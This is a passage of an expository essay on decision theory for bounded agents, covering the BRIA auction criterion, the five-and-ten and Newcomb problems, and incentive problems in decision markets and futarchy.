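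Demski also asked which of these agents would keep their own way of deciding if they could rewrite themselves. Researchers say that a property "tiles" if an agent would preserve it in this way. He expected the permissive theory to do badly on this test, since an agent that believed the physical hypothesis and foresaw a Newcomb problem would want to change itself beforehand. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) makes some progress on this question by sketching basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of updateless decision theory. Earlier work had concentrated on agents that must prove their actions meet some standard, for which Löb's theorem was an obstacle. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out that agents reasoning with probabilities avoid this obstacle, but he gave no positive result. Tiling results can help to choose between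 theories of counterfactuals, but the restrictive theory would still need its own rules or contracts before anyone could test it this way.

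## Judging estimates only by the actions taken

Demski's restrictive theory would give the agent an estimate for every action, including those it doesn't take. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) does not require this, and it leaves the reward of an untaken option undefined. The agent must be right on average about the rewards it gets, and it needs evidence to keep rejecting an option with a higher promised reward.

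### Promises, tests and records

Each day the agent chooses from a finite set of options and outputs an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the reward its choice will bring. It gives no estimate for the other options. It then receives a reward between 0 and 1.

The agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. If e_n is its estimate on day n and r_n is its reward, then for any positive margin, the average of e_n − r_n over the first T days must eventually stay below that margin as T grows. This condition is easy to satisfy by itself, since an agent could estimate 0 every day and choose any action it liked.

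The rest of the criterion compares the agent with a set of *hypotheses*. A hypothesis is a program that, like the agent, outputs a recommended option and an estimate of its reward each day. The designer fixes the set, for example as all such programs that run within some time limit. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis on any day when the hypothesis's estimate is higher than the agent's own.

To test a hypothesis, the agent has to choose the option that the hypothesis recommends. The agent keeps a list of the days that count as tests of each hypothesis. A hypothesis's *record* is the sum, over those days, of the reward received minus the reward the hypothesis promised. If it promised 0.8 on each of three tests and the rewards were 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5, its record is −0.3.

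The agent *covers* a hypothesis if one of these holds:

- it rejects the hypothesis on only finitely many days;
- the record of the hypothesis, read on the days when the agent rejects it, falls to minus infinity.

An agent that does not overestimate and covers every hypothesis in the set is a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA. It need not test a hypothesis that never promises more than the agent's own estimate. But if a hypothesis keeps promising more, the agent must test it infinitely often, however much it has failed so far.

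Oesterheld and colleagues explain why an agent can do badly by following whichever policy has brought the highest average reward. Suppose each day's options are numbers and the reward is the number chosen. If the agent tests "take the largest" mostly on days when every number is below one-half, and tests a worse policy on days with larger numbers, the worse policy can have the higher average. Promises avoid this problem because the agent compares each reward with what the hypothesis promised for that day.

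### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by holding an auction every day. Each hypothesis has an account, which can start at 0. The hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its whole balance, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward.

Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, such as 1/(n·i²) on day n for hypothesis number i. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so it can eventually bid everything it promises. If it is still rejected infinitely often, it must have lost all that money on tests, so its record falls to minus infinity. Accounts never go below 0, so the winners' total losses cannot exceed the total allowance. Over the first million days, the allowances add up to about 24, so the agent overestimates by at most 0.000024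 a day on average.

In the five-and-ten problem, taking 5 yields 0.5 and taking 10 yields 1. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, numbered in the order shown, and the first wins the tie on day 1.

| Day | Bid of "take 5, promise 0.5" | Bid of "take 10, promise 1" | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.458 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.521 | 10 |
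| 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |

On day 5, the second hypothesis has saved enough allowance to win. It pays 0.521, collects 1, and can bid the full amount from then on.

Here, the agent tests the false belief that 10 brings nothing. A hypothesis with this belief can only recommend 10 and promise 0, which doesn't stop another hypothesis from recommending 10 and promising 1. To keep the agent on 5, a rich hypothesis would have to recommend 5 and promise 1. It would then pay 1 each day for a reward of 0.5, so a fortune of 1,000 would last only about 2,000 days, even if it won every tie. By contrast, the rich trader in the inductor's market could misstate the value of 10 without losing money, because the market refunded its contracts on 10.

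If "take 10, promise 1" were tenth on the list instead of second, it would need about 3 × 10^21 days, instead of four, to save enough to outbid 0.5. Raising the allowance to 1/(√n·i²) would cut the wait to about 660 days. But the total allowance over the first million days would then be about 3,300 instead of 24, so bad hypotheses could waste much more.

The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. If each hypothesis runs within some time limit and a program can list them all, the auction needs only that limit multiplied by a factor that may grow as slowly as the designer likes. A BRIA can't run within the limit itself if, on infinitely many days, it has at least two options and an estimate below 1. If it did, a hypothesis could run the agent's program on those days, recommend an option the agent wasn't going to choose, and promise 1. The agent would then reject the hypothesis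 infinitely often without ever testing it.

### Guaranteed average rewards

The first guarantee covers options whose value is easy to compute. Suppose an efficient program can identify an option each day and compute a number L_n, and the agent gets at least L_n whenever it takes that option. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA covering all efficiently computable hypotheses earns, in the limit, an average reward at least as high as the average of the L_n. The hypothesis that recommends this option and promises L_n never has a negative record, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. After some day, then, the agent's estimates are always at least L_n, and because it doesn't overestimate, its average reward must match them.

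With L_n = 1, this theorem covers the five-and-ten problem. It also covers an offer like the one Bob faced from the prediction machine, in which one option always pays 0.5 and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it chooses the second. An agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice and prefer the opposite, which is a contradiction. A BRIA learns to take the 0.5 on all but a vanishing proportion of days, because the other option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it.

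Another theorem covers rewards that only look random. Suppose the option's rewards, on the days the agent takes it, have efficiently computable means μ_n. Suppose also that no rule within the agent's computing power can select an infinite set of those days on which the average reward differs from the average mean. Then, in the limit, the agent's average reward is at least the average of the μ_n. A hypothesis that promises slightly less than μ_n gains on average when the agent tests it, so the agent can't keep rejecting it. If the digits of pi look random in this sense, the agent learns to bet on a distant binary digit when the alternative pays less than 0.5, and to take the alternative when it pays more.

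This partly addresses the harder problem Eisenstat had in mind. Suppose that whenever the agent takes 10, a long program runs and returns 0.9 seven times in ten and 0 otherwise, in a pattern the agent can't predict. The average is 0.63, so the agent learns to do at least that well without proving anything about the programs.

All these guarantees concern long-run averages. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent could estimate 1 every day, take 5 on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and take 10 on all other days. No hypothesis can promise more than 1, and the errors become so rare that the average overestimate tends to 0. This agent therefore meets the criterion, even if its choices matter only on the days that are powers of 2.

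### Two agents of this kind

Oesterheld and colleagues also consider two BRIAs that play the same game against each other every day. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the earlier payoffs, a player can guarantee herself 1 by defecting, or 1/3 once the payoffs are divided by 3 to fit the scale from 0 to 1. They prove that for any pattern of play that gives each player more than she could guarantee with a single fixed action, some pair of BRIAs converges to that pattern or arbitrarily close to it. Conversely, if the hypotheses include at least the simplest fixed recommendations, each agent's average payoff in the limit is at least the amount she could guarantee.

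The proof constructs a pair of agents for each pattern. For mutual cooperation, both players could cooperate on 96% of days and always estimate 1.8. The other 4% would be test days, divided equally among the four combinations of player and tested action. On each test day, one player tests an action and her opponent defects, because that hurts her most. The hypothesis "defect, promise 3" then gets only 1, so its record falls by 2 with each test, and "cooperate, promise 1.9" gets 0. Each player averages 1.97 over all days, above her estimate.

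The possibility of cooperation is notable because, according to Oesterheld and colleagues, some standard learning methods necessarily end up defecting. The criterion considers only the current day's reward, so fear of later retaliation does not explain the cooperation. The two agents have to coordinate their test days, and the opponent's behaviour on those days makes defecting look worse than it would be on an ordinary day. The theorem shows that the criterion permits cooperation, but also that it permits play very close to constant defection. It does not show that two separately designed agents would find their way to cooperation.

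### Newcomb's problem and visible forecasts

The predictor in Demski's version of Newcomb's problem is perfect, so the hypothesis "take one box, promise 10 dollars" is right every time the agent follows it, and a BRIA learns to take one box. A trader who believed the same thing could not profit from Demski's counterfactual contracts. Oesterheld and colleagues expect their agents to agree with evidential decision theory in most problems of this kind.

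The same theorem leads to a worse outcome when hypotheses can compute the forecast before the agent chooses. In Garrabrant's problem, the utility was (A_n + 100p)/1000, where p was the price of "the agent takes 5". If p is efficiently computable, a hypothesis can recommend 10, promise exactly (10 + 100p)/1000, and always be right. To earn that much on average, the agent has to take 10 nearly every day. Once the forecast reflects this habit, the agent does as badly as the exploring agent did. It would also take both boxes in Agent Simulates Predictor if its hypotheses had time to reproduce the predictor's calculation. Giving up estimates for untaken actions therefore doesn't solve the problem that led to choosing policies early.

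Oesterheld and colleagues use another Newcomb-like problem to criticise *regret*, the usual standard for learning agents. Regret measures how much more the agent could have got from another option. Let p be the probability that the agent takes option 1. Option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes option 1 gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25. An agent that always takes option 2 gets 0.25 and has no regret, so minimising regret here means earning the least. A causal decision theorist wouldn't be troubled by this, since option 2 does pay more for any fixed p above 0.

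### What happens to beliefs

A logical inductor can assign a probability to any arithmetical sentence, whether or not a decision depends on it. A BRIA estimates only the reward of its own choice. If someone offers it a bet on a digit of pi, its choice reveals something like an opinion about the digit, but the BRIA criterion doesn't require its opinions about different sentences to be consistent with each other.

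An agent that learns only from rewards also cannot learn about some logical sentences. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) notes that earlier decision problems about logical facts, including some of Oesterheld's, need a payout at a fixed time, so they can only involve questions that a finite calculation settles by then. A bet on whether there are infinitely many twin primes might never pay out, but a logical inductor can still assign the claim a probability.

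In return, a BRIA gets a guarantee about its choices without having to keep every action's probability above some minimum. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that an inductor with random or pseudorandom exploration could be used to build a BRIA. But they don't want to require randomness, because a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the agent's situation, and some agents may have no source of randomness that their environment can't predict. They leave open whether a stronger criterion could also give the agent coherent beliefs.

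### Tests that are costly or irreversible

A BRIA still has to experiment. For any given option, some efficiently computable hypothesis recommends it and promises a reward of 1. If the option keeps being available and the agent's estimate stays below 1, the agent must try it infinitely often, however bad it is.

The auction keeps ordinary losses small. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list promises 1 for an option that always brings 0, and the best rival bids 0.5. With the smaller allowance, the first hypothesis receives about 14 over the first million days and pays at least 0.5 for nearly every test, so the agent takes the bad option about 28 times. An agent that explored the option on 1% of days would take it about 10,000 times.

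This doesn't help if the first test is fatal. The criterion is also myopic, since it counts only the reward from the current decision. If an option yields a reward of 1 today but ruins every later day, a hypothesis that predicted a reward of 1 still counts as accurate. A designer could exclude hypotheses that recommend dangerous options from the set, but would have to know in advance which options are dangerous.

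Oesterheld and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a different auction, with bids on combinations of decisions, could account for later rewards. *Economy of Minds* (2026) analyses a similar auction in which AI agents bid for the right to act. If every bid is within β of the long-run value of letting that agent act, the winner's value is within 2β of the best available agent's. Such bids could reflect irreversible harm, but the theorem assumes they are accurate, whereas a BRIA has to test its hypotheses to learn which promised rewards are reliable.

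### Decision markets

Economists have run into the same problem with refunded bets. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which experts forecast the result of each option. The decision maker takes the option with the best forecast and cancels the bets on the others, as in a market for conditional contracts.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) show in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* how an expert can profit by lying in such a market. A company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever has the higher market probability of making a profit. The market currently gives solar a probability of 2/3 and wind 2/5. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks the probability for solar should be 1/3. If she reports both beliefs honestly, the company chooses wind, the market cancels her correction to solar, and she earns nothing. If she reports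 1/3 for solar but 0 for wind, the company chooses solar and she is paid for her correction. Her expected gain is 2/9 under a standard scoring rule, and the company invests in the option she considers worse.

Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. Chen and colleagues report that the pair showed that no scoring rule can make honesty the expert's uniquely best strategy if the decision maker picks an option by a deterministic rule. The 2014 paper proves that in a market, honesty can be uniquely best only if every option has a positive probability of being chosen. Suppose two experts disagree only about an option that the company will certainly not take. Any given forecast then has the same expected score for both experts, so a forecast that is best for one is also best for the other, and it can't be honest for both because they disagree.

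If every option has a positive probability, the market can restore the incentive to report honestly by dividing each score by the probability of the option taken. If the company chooses solar 5% of the time, the market multiplies the score for solar by 20. The expert's expected gain from correcting solar is then 0.05 × 20 × 2/9 = 2/9, whatever she reports about wind. She no longer has a reason to influence the decision, at least if she considers only her current forecast and not how it might mislead later traders.

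In the inductor's market, the rich trader loses 99 cents per contract on the one day in a hundred when the agent explores. Chen's rule would raise this loss to 99 dollars. Larger losses could make even very rare exploration costly to a trader who lies, but only if she could pay. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues find a similar limit for the decision maker, whose possible losses grow without bound as the probability of taking any option approaches 0. The decision maker must also sometimes take an option that the market has just rated the worst.

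Even accurate conditional forecasts may not be what the decision maker needs. Hanson has also proposed futarchy, a form of government that adopts policies based on such markets. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight objects that these markets estimate how likely a result is given that a policy is adopted, which can differ from how likely adopting the policy would make it. This is the difference between conditional and counterfactual expectations. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* credits Oesterheld with observing in 2017 that futarchy implements evidential decision theory.

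Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that he had discussed the problem since 1999. His remedies were to let people with inside information trade, to announce the time of each decision clearly, and to make some decisions at random. In *Decision Selection Bias* he suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise be adopted, which is less harmful than adopting proposals that would otherwise be rejected. Random rejection tests what happens without a policy that traders favor. But it would not fix the equivalent of the five-and-ten problem, because a good policy that traders wrongly considered harmful would still never be tried.

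### Asking for less than a full forecast

A decision maker can also avoid random decisions by asking the expert only for a recommendation. Chen and colleagues show that a decision maker who wants the highest expected value can give a single expert an incentive to recommend the best option, and can then always follow the advice. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) cites a 2020 result by Oesterheld and Conitzer that when an expert's report determines the decision, the only forecast the decision maker can get her to give truthfully is the expected utility of the option she recommends. A hypothesis in the BRIA auction also provides a recommendation and its expected reward.

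*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) extends Othman and Sandholm's result and confirms that no score can strictly reward accuracy about untaken options. It also gives a way to get a full forecast for the option taken, if the decision maker knows that the expected utilities of any two options differ by at least some amount Δ. The expert's pay depends mainly on the utility achieved, plus an accuracy bonus too small, relative to Δ, to make a worse recommendation worthwhile.

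*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that two or more predictors competing for accuracy in a zero-sum game have no incentive to influence which option the decision maker takes. The decision maker can then always take the best option. The paper also proves that only zero-sum competition makes this possible. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists such competition among the known ways around the problem, along with choosing randomly, compensating experts for decisions they dislike, and scoring forecasts on a substitute outcome that the decision doesn't affect. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) develops the substitute-outcome approach, so that the decision maker no longer has to choose options with worse forecasts.

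The market refunds both sides' bets on untaken actions, so an inductor's traders are not in a zero-sum contest over those actions. An agent also cannot always find a substitute outcome for an action it has never tried. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) studies the related problem of telling which of two decision makers is better without seeing what the rejected decisions would have led to. It proves that this is possible, but only by accepting worse decisions along the way.
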